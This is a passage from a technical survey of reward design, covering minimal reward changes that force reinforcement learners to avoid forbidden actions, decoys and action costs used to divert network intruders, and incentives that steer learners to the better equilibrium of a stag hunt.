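A large number of policies does not by itself make the problem hard. Suppose a program shows each visitor to a website one of several offers, and its choice does not affect which visitor comes next. There are as many policies as before, but the designer can deal with each state separately, and Banihashem and colleagues give an exact formula for the second version of the problem in this case.

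In each state, the designer finds a level x. Every action worth more than x drops to x, except for the allowed action with the highest base reward, a*, whose reward becomes x + ε/μ. Here μ is the share of time the learner spends in that state. The level satisfies

Σ max(R(a) − x, 0) = x + ε/μ − R(a*),

where the sum covers every action except a*. The reductions on the left add up to exactly the increase on the right.

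Suppose the learner is always in the same state, where the forbidden action is worth 10, the allowed action is worth 6, and the margin is 1. The equation becomes 10 − x = x − 5, so x = 7.5. The designer lowers the forbidden action's value to 7.5 and raises the allowed action's value to 8.5.

| Change | Forbidden action | Allowed action | Modification size | Bonus paid per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
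| Smallest change | 7.5 | 8.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| Penalty alone | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Bonus alone | 10 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Splitting the change helps because straight-line distance squares each part before adding them. Two changes of 2.5 give √12.5, or about 3.54, while one change of 5 gives √25, or 5. If the designer added up the changes instead, all three rows would come to 5.

The penalty alone still has the lowest realised cost because the learner never incurs the penalty, while the smallest change costs the designer 2.5 on every step.

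The advantage over using penalties alone grows with the number of tempting forbidden actions. If there are three, worth 10, 9 and 8, the level is x = 8. The designer lowers the first by 2 and the second by 1, leaves the third alone and raises the allowed action from 6 to 9, a change of size 3.74. With penalties alone, the designer would have to lower all three to 5, a change of size 7.07.

Rarely visited states need larger reward changes, as they do when forcing a single policy. If the learner is in the state only a tenth of the time, the gap between the two actions' rewards has to be 10 instead of 1. The forbidden action's reward then drops from 10 to 3 and the allowed action's rises from 6 to 13, a change of size 9.9.

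The formula also shows that the second version of the problem can require unnecessary changes. Suppose two allowed actions are both worth 8 and the forbidden one is worth 4. The learner already avoids the forbidden action by a wide margin, so the original problem requires no change. The second version still has to separate the two allowed actions, so it moves one to 8.5 and the other to 7.5, a change of size 0.71.

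In these tasks, λ makes no difference to the second version. The allowed action with the highest base reward also needs the smallest change to become best, so the designer never has to choose between a small change and a good score. If a change made a worse allowed action best, swapping the new rewards of these two actions would give a smaller change.

When actions do affect the future, the designer can spread a change over many steps. Suppose the routes in the two-route task, which return 6 and 4, have no steps in common. Taking 0.2 from each of the short route's four steps and adding 0.2 to each of the long route's six closes the gap of 2. The size of this change is only 0.63, compared with 2 for a single penalty, but it adds 1.2 to the reward for each trip on the long route. A slightly larger change would provide the margin.

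### Adding prohibitions one at a time

For general tasks, Banihashem and colleagues designed a local search called Constrain&Optimize. It starts with the acceptable policy that has the highest base score and estimates the change needed to force it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, beginning with the one where the policy's action falls furthest short of the learner's preferred action. In each state, it temporarily adds the policy's action to the forbidden ones, finds the best remaining policy and calculates the objective for forcing that policy instead.

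If the new objective is lower, the algorithm adopts the new policy, keeps the extra prohibition and begins another round. It stops when no single extra prohibition helps. The search must end because each round removes an allowed action, and by the algorithm's own estimates the result is never worse than forcing the best acceptable policy. The algorithm may miss an improvement that requires two extra prohibitions at once.

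For a prohibition, Banihashem and colleagues also add the modification size to λ times the score lost, and bound this total using the base score that the best acceptable policy gives up. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total is at least 1.05 times the base score given up. If μ_min is 5%, it is at most 21 times that amount, plus a term for the margin.

### Three small grids

Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm in three navigation tasks, with λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Most moves give a reward of −1, and a learner that reaches a goal returns to the start.

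- In the cliff task, the goal gives 20 and the designer forbids moves onto cells at the edge of a cliff.
- In the action-hacking task, three goals give 50, 10 and 5. The designer expects that someone may tamper with the action leading to the first goal once the learner is in use, and so forbids it.
- In the grass-and-mud task, two goals give 50 each, four grass cells give 10 each and a mud cell gives −2. The learner likes walking on the grass, which the designer wants to protect.

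They compared the search with three simpler choices of which policy to force. The first was the learner's original best policy, which breaks the prohibition but shows how much the margin alone adds to the objective. The second was the best acceptable policy. The third, QGreedy, minimizes the largest loss at any single state. The table gives the objective, where lower is better.

| Task | Original best policy (not acceptable) | Best acceptable policy | QGreedy | Local search |
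|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff task, the search found no policy better than the best acceptable one, which takes a longer path away from the edge. QGreedy chose a policy that moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it. Each move would sacrifice little if the learner then headed for the goal, but under this policy the learner never heads for the goal.

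The search helped most in the action-hacking task, where it sent the learner to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10. On the way to the goal worth 10, one step takes the learner towards the forbidden goal a fifth of the time, and the designer then has to outweigh a reward of 50. A learner heading for the goal worth 5 avoids that step, so the designer mainly has to make up the difference between 5 and 10. The objective fell by 11.14, and since no acceptable policy has a higher base score than the best one, the change to the rewards must have shrunk by at least that much.

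In the grass-and-mud task, the designer asked only that the learner keep off the grass, but the search sent it to the other goal. That goal earned less base reward but required a smaller change to the reward. With a large enough λ, the designer would accept a larger change to keep the learner going to the original goal.

When Banihashem and colleagues varied the settings, a higher λ favoured the best acceptable policy and a larger margin disfavoured it. The search did at least as well as both acceptable alternatives in every setting they tried. However, the tasks were tiny, and the algorithm works only where the designer can list every state and action.

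### What the designer has to know

The method assumes that the designer knows the base rewards and where every action leads. The learner then receives a full description of the task with the altered rewards and plans almost perfectly before acting. A learner that was still exploring would take some forbidden actions, which could defeat the purpose of forbidding them if even one does serious harm. Other researchers have relaxed these assumptions for related problems.

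Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the learner estimate their penalty for unsafe end states as it learns, so the designer doesn't need to know where actions lead. The learner keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest minus the highest, so estimates ranging from −6 to 4 give a reward of −10. The method also works without a list of states. Simulated robots moving freely on a plane learned to reach their goals while avoiding obstacles, whereas robots trained with earlier methods often hit them. But the method doesn't try to keep the overall change to the rewards small. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack for forcing a learner to adopt one particular policy. The attacker needs no advance knowledge of the environment or the learner's algorithm, and does nearly as well as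 a fully informed one.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a designer who adds bonuses within a budget to draw the learner to certain states, but is unsure how the learner will respond. In one example, the learner can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the designer wants it to pass through a cell on the way to the second. A bonus of 1 on that cell makes the two routes worth the same, so the designer's payoff is 1 or 0 depending on how the learner breaks the tie. A designer with a budget of 1.2 could offer all of it and succeed even if the learner perceived the bonus as only 1.01.

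Wu and colleagues prove that a bonus plan with room to spare exists whenever the designer could get the best possible result without spending the whole budget, assuming ties are broken in the designer's favor. This doesn't require the learner to have a unique best policy. In a second example, two paths pass through the same bonus cell to the same goal, so no bonus can make the learner prefer one, but the designer values both equally. The original version of Banihashem and colleagues' problem allows such ties between acceptable policies, while the second version changes the reward to break them.

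Wu and colleagues also cover a learner that chooses partly at random, much like the softmax learner described earlier. The designer loses at most a fraction 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ)) of its payoff, where τ is the temperature and b is the gap in return between the learner's best and next-best policies. With five actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, that limit is 32% if b is 1 and 8% if b is 4. In their method, the designer still has to know how actions change the state.

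People also depart from perfect planning in systematic ways. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, model agents that look only a few steps ahead and agents that give too much weight to the present. An agent that looks three steps ahead ignores a penalty that comes on the fifth step. In their model of present bias, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its size, so with k = 1 a penalty four steps away counts for a fifth of its size. They proved that a designer who wrongly assumes the agent is far-sighted may get almost none of the reward that a correct model would bring. In an experiment with 300 online workers, the changes their algorithms chose influenced people's decisions and increased the total payoff.

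## Diverting an intruder in a computer network with action costs and decoys

The defender of a computer network can influence an intruder's plan of attack by changing what he believes about the network. She can't change how much he wants his target, such as a customer database, and he receives no rewards from her, whereas the learner in most of the cases so far received the altered rewards. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, study a defender who makes some steps of an attack look costly and sets up decoys, which are fake targets that look real. She wants the plan that looks best to the intruder to end at a decoy.

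Here the defender is the designer and the intruder is the learner. Costs on attack steps are added penalties, and the value a decoy seems to have is an added bonus. Unlike the bonuses in earlier sections, the intruder never receives this one. An intruder who expects a reward of 2 from a decoy gets 0, so the defender's only expense is building and maintaining it.

### The network as a decision process

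The model is a probabilistic attack graph. Each state is a point the intruder can reach in the network, and each action is an attack step that succeeds, fails or leads somewhere else with known probabilities. Reaching a real target brings a reward and ends the attack. Every other state has a base reward of 0.

The defender can give certain actions a negative reward, x(s, a) ≤ 0, and certain states a decoy value, y(s) ≥ 0. The decoy values can total at most a budget h. The action costs have no such limit, but she can place them only on a fixed list of actions. A decoy also ends the attack, so it changes where the intruder's path leads as well as the reward he expects.

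The defender receives 1 if the intruder reaches a decoy and 0 otherwise, including when he gives up. She wants to maximise her expected payoff, which Ma and colleagues describe as the probability that he reaches a decoy. This description is exact only without discounting, because discounting reduces the payoff for later arrivals.

The decoy has to be worth more to the intruder than its next-best option. Suppose γ = 0.9, a real target worth 1 is three steps away, and a decoy is five steps away. The real target is then worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to the intruder, so the decoy's value has to exceed 0.729/0.9⁵, or about 1.23. If the defender puts a cost of 0.2 on the first step towards the real target, attacking it is worth 0.529, and a decoy value of 0.9 is enough. If the cost is 0.73, the real target is no longer worth attacking, and any decoy with a positive value is enough.

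A defender who could put unlimited costs on every route to the target would therefore hardly need a decoy budget. The model restrains her by limiting which actions she can change. In the experiments, no added cost was larger than 1 and several were exactly 1, which suggests a size limit that the formal definition leaves out.

### Anticipating the intruder's response

The defender sets the action costs and decoy values, and the intruder then picks his best plan. To evaluate one set of costs and values, the defender has to solve the intruder's whole planning problem. As in the problem of choosing bonuses within a budget, the defender's payoff changes in jumps, and two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general.

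Ma and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the decoys' locations in advance. For a given intruder policy, the defender's payoff depends on where the decoys are and not on how much they promise. She can therefore search for the intruder policy she would most like to see, among those that some permitted combination of costs and decoy values would produce. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

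1. It takes the policy the defender would like and looks for the costs and decoy values that bring the intruder's response as close to it as possible.
2. It changes that response slightly in the defender's favour, by shifting probability towards actions that lead to decoys. The result becomes the new desired policy.

It stops when the defender's payoff no longer improves by more than a small amount.

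The first step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward would explain someone's behaviour. The behaviour normally comes from observing an expert, but here the defender makes it up and uses the inferred reward to decide what to fake. This version of the method assumes that the intruder chooses actions by softmax.

For example, suppose a real target worth 1 and a decoy are equally far away, the temperature is 1, and the decoy budget is 3. The defender wants the intruder to choose the decoy every time, but even if she spends the whole budget, he chooses it only 88% of the time. Adding a cost of 1 to attacking the real target raises this to 95%. In a larger network, the second step would then look for other places where his route could change.

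The search can miss the best solution, so Ma and colleagues suggest running it from several starting policies and comparing the results with an upper limit, which is the payoff the defender would get if the intruder did what the defender wanted.

### What decoys and action costs achieved

The experiments used a small attack graph with one real target, and grids with cells for targets, decoys and sensors. An intruder who enters a sensor cell fails. In the grids, each move has a one-in-five chance of going sideways. The decoy budget was 3 in the attack graph and 4 in the smaller grid.

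| Environment | Defence | Intruder reaches a real target | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | None | 60.33% | 0.149 |
| Attack graph | Decoys | 8.63% | 0.653 |
| 6×6 grid, first decoy sites | None | 98.98% | 0.000 |
| 6×6 grid, first decoy sites | Decoys | 9.9% | 0.388 |
| 6×6 grid, first decoy sites | Decoys and action costs | 8.6% | 0.394 |
| 6×6 grid, second decoy sites | None | 98.97% | 0.000 |
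| 6×6 grid, second decoy sites | Decoys | 3.99% | 0.699 |
| 6×6 grid, second decoy sites | Decoys and action costs | 0.29% | 0.730 |
| 10×10 grid | None | 82.43% | 0.002 |
| 10×10 grid | Decoys | 5.1% | 0.403 |

Most of the defender's improvement came from decoys. Adding action costs raised the defender's payoff by only 0.006 at the first pair of sites and 0.031 at the second, although at the second they removed most of the intruder's remaining chance of success. The defender could put costs on only seven of the grid's 144 combinations of cell and move, and the decoys had already drawn most attacks away. With action costs, the defender also used slightly less of the decoy budget, as total decoy values fell from 3.84 to 3.67 at the first sites and from 2.14 to 2.05 at the second. Ma and colleagues didn't test action costs alone, so the results don't show how well penalties would work without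 decoys.

Moving the decoys raised the payoff from them by 0.31, far more than adding costs did, perhaps partly because one of the new sites is closer to the start and the payoff is higher for early arrivals. But the algorithm does not choose the sites. A run took about 23 seconds on the 6×6 grid and 186 seconds on the 10×10 grid. Trying all 630 pairs of cells on the smaller grid would therefore take about four hours, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more decoys.

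### Intruders who plan imperfectly

An intruder who is nearly indifferent between two plans can undo the defence while giving up almost none of his own payoff. Shuo Wu and colleagues, whose work also appeared in the previous section, tested this on a similar attack graph and similar grids. They compared an ordinary optimal choice of decoy values with one that stayed as far as possible from a tie between the intruder's plans. In their 6×6 grid, both choices gave the defender a payoff of 0.433 against an intruder who broke ties in her favour. But if he would accept any plan within 0.001 of his best, her payoff could fall to 0.107 with the ordinary choice and to 0.379 with the safer one.

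In the paper's attack graph, the ordinary choice put 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, while the safer choice split the full budget of 4 between them. Both could earn the defender 0.655, but the ordinary choice earned only 0.248 if the intruder broke ties against her. The defender is therefore better off spending the full decoy budget if she doesn't know how the intruder breaks ties.

A safety margin didn't help when the intruder's choices were random enough. In the 10×10 grid, the safer choice earned 0.489 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.001 at 0.1. A defender who knew the higher temperature and planned for it could still have earned 0.194. The drop probably occurs because the model represents randomness as a bonus for unpredictable actions at every step. With four actions and a temperature of 0.1, this bonus can reach 0.14 per step. The intruder stops receiving it when he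 reaches a decoy and the attack ends, so he may do better by wandering. A real intruder who makes mistakes might not behave this way.

People also make systematic mistakes about probabilities. Bo Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, model an adversary who follows prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky options. He gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to likely ones. With the settings in their small example, he treats a 1% chance as nearly 6% and a 95% chance as about 78%. He chooses between two actions worth 2.3 and 2.5 on average, but they seem to him worth 2.07 and 1.86. Because he picks actions in proportion to their apparent worth, he takes the inferior one 53% of the time. Without the bias he would take it 48% of the time, so the defender gains only a little from the bias here.

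The adversary modelled by Bo Wu and colleagues also considers only the immediate reward, so the defender has to change the rewards next to him. In a simulation based on crime counts at 35 intersections in San Francisco, they divided 400 hours of police patrols among the intersections, and each extra hour made crime there less rewarding. One intersection with 48 recorded crimes received 106 hours. The simulated criminal had a 0.19 probability of reaching any of three sensitive intersections, below the permitted 0.3. They didn't compare this plan with an even division of the hours, so the benefit of modelling the bias is unclear.

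### Intruders who suspect a trap

A fake penalty works only as long as the intruder believes in it. If he tries a step that looks difficult and finds it easy, his plan changes as if the defender had removed a real penalty. The same happens when he recognises a decoy.

In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023) limit how long a hidden defender may interfere before the intruder becomes suspicious. In their example, a thief in a showroom believes that automatic doors open at random. The defender secretly chooses which door opens and tries to steer him into a trap. She changes the outcomes of his actions, not his rewards, and uses only outcomes he already considers possible.

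She may do this for K steps. To calculate K, Cates and colleagues assume that the thief compares two explanations for what he sees. Either his model of the building is right, or he understands nothing and any room could come next with equal probability. K is the length of the shortest possible sequence of events that the second explanation accounts for better than the first.

This test can miss an obvious pattern. Suppose the showroom has 12 rooms and the thief expects one of three doors to open, each with probability 1/3. The second explanation gives every room a probability of 1/12, so it never fits better, even if the same door opens ten times in a row. A thief who considered that somebody might be controlling the doors would become suspicious much sooner, because under his own model a given door opens three times in a row with probability only 1/27.

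The defender was effective under these assumptions. She reduced the intruder's expected return from 0.94 to 0.32 in a 4×4 grid, and from 0.83 to 0.33 in an 8×8 grid. In two other kinds of task, she could guarantee that he ended up in a trap. But the intruder expected to slip on half his moves, which gave her many chances to hide her interference, and the researchers capped K at 15 steps.

An intruder who suspects decoys in general may not change his plan. In the earlier example, a decoy that promises 2 is worth 1.18 to the intruder at the start, compared with 0.729 for the real target. If he thinks that any target is as likely to be fake as real, both values halve and he still heads for the decoy. He changes his plan only if he distrusts the decoy more than the real target. If he is sure that the other target is real, he switches to it when he thinks the decoy has less than a 62% chance of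 being real. He might single out a decoy for suspicion if it looks twice as valuable as anything else.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, tested the effect of a warning on 123 professional red teamers, who attack networks to find their weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, and some participants in each group were warned that there might be deception. The table gives the average number of detectable attempts to attack real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known way of breaking into Windows machines.

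| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on how far participants got. Participants who were warned and faced decoys made the fewest attempts on real machines, and they targeted more decoys than those who faced decoys without a warning. Some of them seem to have looked for the deception. Only one participant identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

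These results support the use of decoys, but they don't test the mechanism in Ma and colleagues' model, where reaching a decoy ends the attack. In the experiment, some decoys looked like real machines and others seemed to have extra weaknesses. Attackers wasted time on them because every attempt to break in failed, but they were free to move on afterwards. They also faced no consequences for being caught. The benefit is even harder to measure in working networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organisations and found that outcomes were not always easy to measure.

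### Intruders who hide their aim

In Ma and colleagues' model, the defender knows which targets the intruder wants and how much each is worth to him. If the real target in the earlier example were worth 2 to him instead of 1, a decoy would have to appear to be worth 2.47 instead of 1.23. If he wanted a different machine from the one she expected, she might put costs on steps he never meant to take.

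She could try to infer his aim from his movements, but he can mislead her. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) take the perspective of an agent crossing a network under observation. The observer can block part of the network or raise the cost of some routes. She estimates the probability of each possible destination from the agent's path so far, then chooses the intervention she expects to increase the agent's costs most.

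Suppose there are two destinations, A and B, and the observer can block either one, which adds 6 steps to the route there. She blocks whichever she thinks is the agent's more likely destination. An agent bound for A can first walk towards B, which adds 2 steps to its route. If she blocks B, the agent takes 2 extra steps instead of 6. If she waits until it turns back and then blocks A, it takes 8 extra steps, and if she never intervenes, it has wasted 2 steps.

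Suttle and colleagues give the agent two ways to plan its deception. It can keep the observer's expected gain from intervening low, or it can lead her to choose the intervention that harms the agent least. With both methods, the agent ignores destinations that the observer can't obstruct, whereas with earlier methods it sometimes made pointless detours towards them.

The timing of the intervention made a large difference in the two test grids. From step 1 to step 5 in the first grid, and from step 19 to step 30 in the second, the observer's beliefs were sensitive to the agent's position and her intervention had a large effect on its costs. When she intervened during these steps, the new methods generally did as well as or better than planning for the worst case, though in the second grid an older method overtook them after step 26. Outside these steps the results were mixed, and in the first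 grid the older methods did better.

The observer in these tests was misinformed, like the intruder in Ma and colleagues' model, because she assumed that the agent was heading more or less directly for its destination. Ma and colleagues' defender avoids this trick because she sets the costs and decoys before the attack begins, but she then has to learn the intruder's aim from some other source. Wei and colleagues' method of using bonuses to tell types of learner apart could help if decoys replaced the bonuses. The method allows the types to value the same public bonus differently, but the defender has to know those values in advance.

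If the same intruder returns many times, he may also accept a worse result now to mislead her about later attacks. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies this problem in a general game between a leader who sets incentives and a follower with private aims. When the follower responds only to the current round, the leader's total loss from not knowing those aims can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds. A follower who plans ahead may prefer to make that loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so that the leader's average loss per round does not fall however long she spends learning.

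## Moving two learners to the better outcome of a stag hunt

In most of the cases so far, a learner gave up some base reward by doing what the designer wanted. But two learners can be stuck in an outcome that gives both of them less base reward than another would, because neither gains by changing its behaviour on its own. A designer who moves both to the better outcome can raise their base rewards, and can sometimes remove the penalty afterwards without losing the new behaviour.

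The usual example is the stag hunt. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and gathering food alone. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use these rewards for a player:

| | Other player hunts | Other player gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each player sticks to one action. If both hunt, a player who switches to gathering lowers their payoff from 5 to 4. If both gather, a player who switches to hunting lowers their payoff from 2 to 0.

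### Why learners often settle on gathering

If a learner expects the other to hunt with probability q, hunting is worth 5q and gathering is worth 2 + 2q, so hunting is better only when q is above 2/3. Early in training, when both learners choose roughly at random, hunting earns 2.5 on average and gathering earns 3. Each learner therefore gathers more often, which makes hunting even less attractive to the other.

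The learners in Huang and colleagues' example use natural policy gradient, which at each step raises the log-odds of an action in proportion to its advantage over the alternative. If the steps are small, learners that start out hunting with probabilities x and y end up hunting together only if x² + xy + y² is greater than x + y. About 26% of all starting points meet this condition. Even a learner that starts out hunting 90% of the time ends up gathering if its partner starts out hunting less than about 35% of the time.

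### A penalty that nobody pays in the end

Suppose the designer penalizes each player by p whenever both gather. With p = 3, two gatherers each get −1. Hunting is then the best reply to either action, since it earns 5 instead of 4 against a hunter and 0 instead of −1 against a gatherer. Any penalty above 2 has this effect.

A penalty p smaller than 2 lowers how sure each learner must be that the other will hunt before it hunts too, from 2/3 to (2 − p)/(3 − p). At p = 1 this threshold is 1/2, so a penalty slightly above 1 is enough for learners that expect each other to choose at random. A learner needs a penalty of 2 only if it is certain its partner will gather.

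Once both learners hunt, neither is penalized. But if both keep gathering for 20 rounds before they switch, each loses 60 in penalties. Hunting together brings each an extra 3 per round, so recovering that loss takes another 20 rounds.

The designer can then remove the penalty. In the two-route example, an ideal learner went back to the short route as soon as the penalty fell below the reward gap. Here each learner keeps hunting, because hunting is the best reply to a hunter under the base reward alone. They return to gathering only if something, such as a run of mistakes, makes one learner less than 2/3 confident that the other will hunt.

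### Outcomes that promises can secure for nothing

A designer who cannot impose fines can get the same result by promising 3 to anyone who hunts alone. A lone hunter then gets 3, which is more than the 2 from gathering, and the designer owes nothing when both hunt.

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out when such promises cost nothing. The designer can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does, and the players have to believe the promises. It can't change the rules, forbid an action or collect money from the players. The players need only avoid dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

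For a chosen outcome z, the lowest total the designer must actually pay is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ is player i's reward, x is any action open to that player, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. The price is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from z alone. It is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium.

The designer has to make each player's part in z the best reply to anything the others might do, so it may promise large sums. But most of these promises apply only in cases where another player departs from z. If the promises lead everyone to play their part in z, those cases never arise, and the designer pays only what it takes to stop each player from departing when the others comply.

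In the stag hunt, keeping both players hunting requires no penalty. Keeping the first player hunting while the second gathers requires penalties totaling 3, because the hunter could gain 2 by gathering and the gatherer could gain 1 by hunting. Keeping both players gathering also requires no penalty, so a designer with bad intentions could hold them there just as easily.

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two users of a fast and a slow machine. A user alone on the fast machine gets 6 and one alone on the slow machine gets 4, but sharing a machine halves its value to each. To keep them apart, the designer promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user then always prefers the fast machine and the second the slow one, so the designer pays nothing. Promises slightly above 1 and 4 would also have worked,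 but since the designer pays nothing either way, it has no reason to promise less unless it cares about the size of the modification.

If the designer would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises becomes NP-hard, much as it did when a designer only forbade certain actions.

### Learners known only to have vanishing regret

Players who avoid dominated actions from the start never collect the promised payments, but learning programs have to discover which actions are dominated and may collect a good deal along the way. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023) studies how much a designer has to pay such learners when it knows almost nothing about how they learn.

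They assume only that each learner's regret vanishes, meaning that its average per round tends to zero as the game goes on. Regret here is how much more a learner would have earned, including the designer's payments, by always playing its best single strategy against what the others did. Two learners that always gather have no regret, since either would have earned less in every round by hunting alone, so vanishing regret isn't enough to make them hunt.

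With a promise of 3 to a lone hunter, hunting beats gathering by 1 whatever the other learner does. Each choice to gather therefore adds 1 to a learner's regret compared with always hunting. If each learner's regret is at most 1,000 after a million rounds, each has gathered at most 1,000 times. The designer pays only when exactly one of them gathers, so it makes at most 2,000 payments of 3, for a total of 6,000, or 0.006 per round. If the learners' regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the total payment grows no faster than that square root.

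No fixed total budget is enough for every learner of this kind. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing two players in a game with a better and a worse equilibrium and rewards between 0 and 1. After an opening period, the players choose the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments on offer. Otherwise they choose a combination of actions for which the designer owes more than 1/2. A total budget of 100 covers fewer than 200 such rounds, and the opening period lasts 10,000 rounds. However long the game lasts, the players can therefore spend all but about 10,200 rounds in the worse equilibrium, and their regret still vanishes.

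These players are contrived. Ordinary learners would tend to keep hunting together once they had started, and a fixed sum might be enough to get them to start. But a designer who knows only that the players' regret vanishes can't rule out the contrived ones.

The designer can steer the learners with a total payment that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. In the general scheme for one-shot games, a player who takes its target action receives a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other player departs from the target. The target action then beats every alternative by at least α. A larger α moves the learners to the target sooner, but the designer has to keep paying it in every round. When regret grows like √T, the best balance makes α shrink like T^(−1/4), and the average payment and the distance from the target outcome shrink at the same rate. To cut the guaranteed average payment to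 a tenth, the game has to last 10,000 times as long.

The general scheme needs a positive α because in some equilibria a player is indifferent between its target action and another. In the stag hunt, hunting gives a player 1 more reward than gathering when the other player hunts, so α can be zero and the average payment falls at the rate T^(−1/2).

### When the designer sees only the moves played

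The T^(−1/4) rate also holds for games with several moves, as long as the designer sees each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that didn't arise. A designer who sees only the moves actually played may have to promise much more.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a stag hunt in which players are sometimes alone. In the three-player version, each player has a one-in-four chance of being the only one to move, and there is a one-in-four chance of a joint hunt. The players can't tell which situation they are in. A lone player gets 1/2 for gathering and nothing for hunting. In a joint hunt, the players take turns, starting with a random player. If anyone gathers, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. If all three hunt, each gets 1.

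Suppose everyone gathers and the designer wants one player to start hunting. Hunting loses that player 1/2 one time in four, or an average of 1/8 per round. The designer could give it a bonus for hunting when it is on its own, but players are on their own just as often once everyone hunts, so those bonuses would never stop. The only other opportunity is when the player moves first in a joint hunt and the next player gathers, which happens one time in twelve. A bonus there has to exceed 1.5 to outweigh the average loss of 1/8. With n players it has to exceed n/2, so no fixed limit on a single bonus works for every game.

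The method for such games lets the largest payment grow with the size of the game and with the number of rounds T, as T^(1/8). The average payment and the distance from the target are then guaranteed to shrink only at the slower rate of T^(−1/8). At that rate, cutting the average payment to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds.

The problem is difficult because payments can't be negative. A designer who could fine the learners could charge a little over 1/2 for gathering alone. Hunting would then be at least as good as gathering whatever the others did, and the fines would stop once everyone hunted. Monderer and Tennenholtz, and Huang and colleagues, also allow only payments of zero or more.

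### Learners that react only to the present

Huang and colleagues object that learners usually have to take account of everything that has happened so far to keep regret low, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. They study learners whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current reward, including whatever the designer adds. The designer gets a single run with a fixed number of steps and can't reset the learners.

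Two quantities measure how well the designer does. The *steering gap* is how far the learners' final policies fall short of the best possible result for the designer. The *steering cost* is the total added reward that the learners collect. The designer maximises β times the value of the final result, minus the steering cost, so a larger β leads to a smaller gap but a higher steering cost.

If learners follow natural policy gradient and every action starts with a nonzero probability, the designer can bring them as close as it likes to the best outcome, given enough time and a high enough limit on incentives. For example, suppose both learners in a stag hunt start out hunting 10% of the time, the learning rate is 0.01, and the designer wants to raise hunting to 99% in 500 steps. To meet this deadline, hunting needs an average advantage of about 1.36 over gathering. Keeping an even pace takes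 a bonus for hunting of about 3.06 at the start, when hunting trails by 1.7, and 0.39 near the end, when it leads by 0.97 without the bonus.

In the experiment with the two-action stag hunt, each learner's bonus depended only on its own action. The designer therefore couldn't limit bonuses to learners who hunted the stag alone, so some bonuses went to hunting that would have happened anyway. A steering program trained by reinforcement learning still moved the learners to hunting the stag together. In another version, played on a three-by-three grid, the bonuses could depend on what both learners did. The learners were neural networks, and the designer saw only their recent movements. They went for the stag when steered and for hares otherwise.

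### When the designer doesn't know how they learn

The designer may also be unsure how quickly the learners respond. Huang and colleagues tested this case with learning rates that varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0. They compared a steering program built for slow learners, one built for fast learners, and one that updated its estimate of their learning speed as it ran. Success in the table means a steering gap of at most 0.01.

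| Steering program | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes the learners are fast offers too little incentive and usually fails, while one who wrongly assumes they are slow succeeds but uses incentives totaling 2.6 more than necessary. Updating beliefs about the learners' speed avoids most of that excess, but fails with slow learners about one time in eight. If fast and slow learners are equally likely, always assuming they are slow requires about 13% more incentive than updating beliefs but hardly ever fails, so a designer who cares mainly about the result might prefer it.

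A larger test had ten players with no rewards of their own, and the designer benefited only if all ten chose the same action. Some players were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when the designer paid them a lot, and so collected payments for longer. The designer didn't know which players were avaricious or how much payment it took to slow them down. With three possibilities per player, there were 59,049 combinations.

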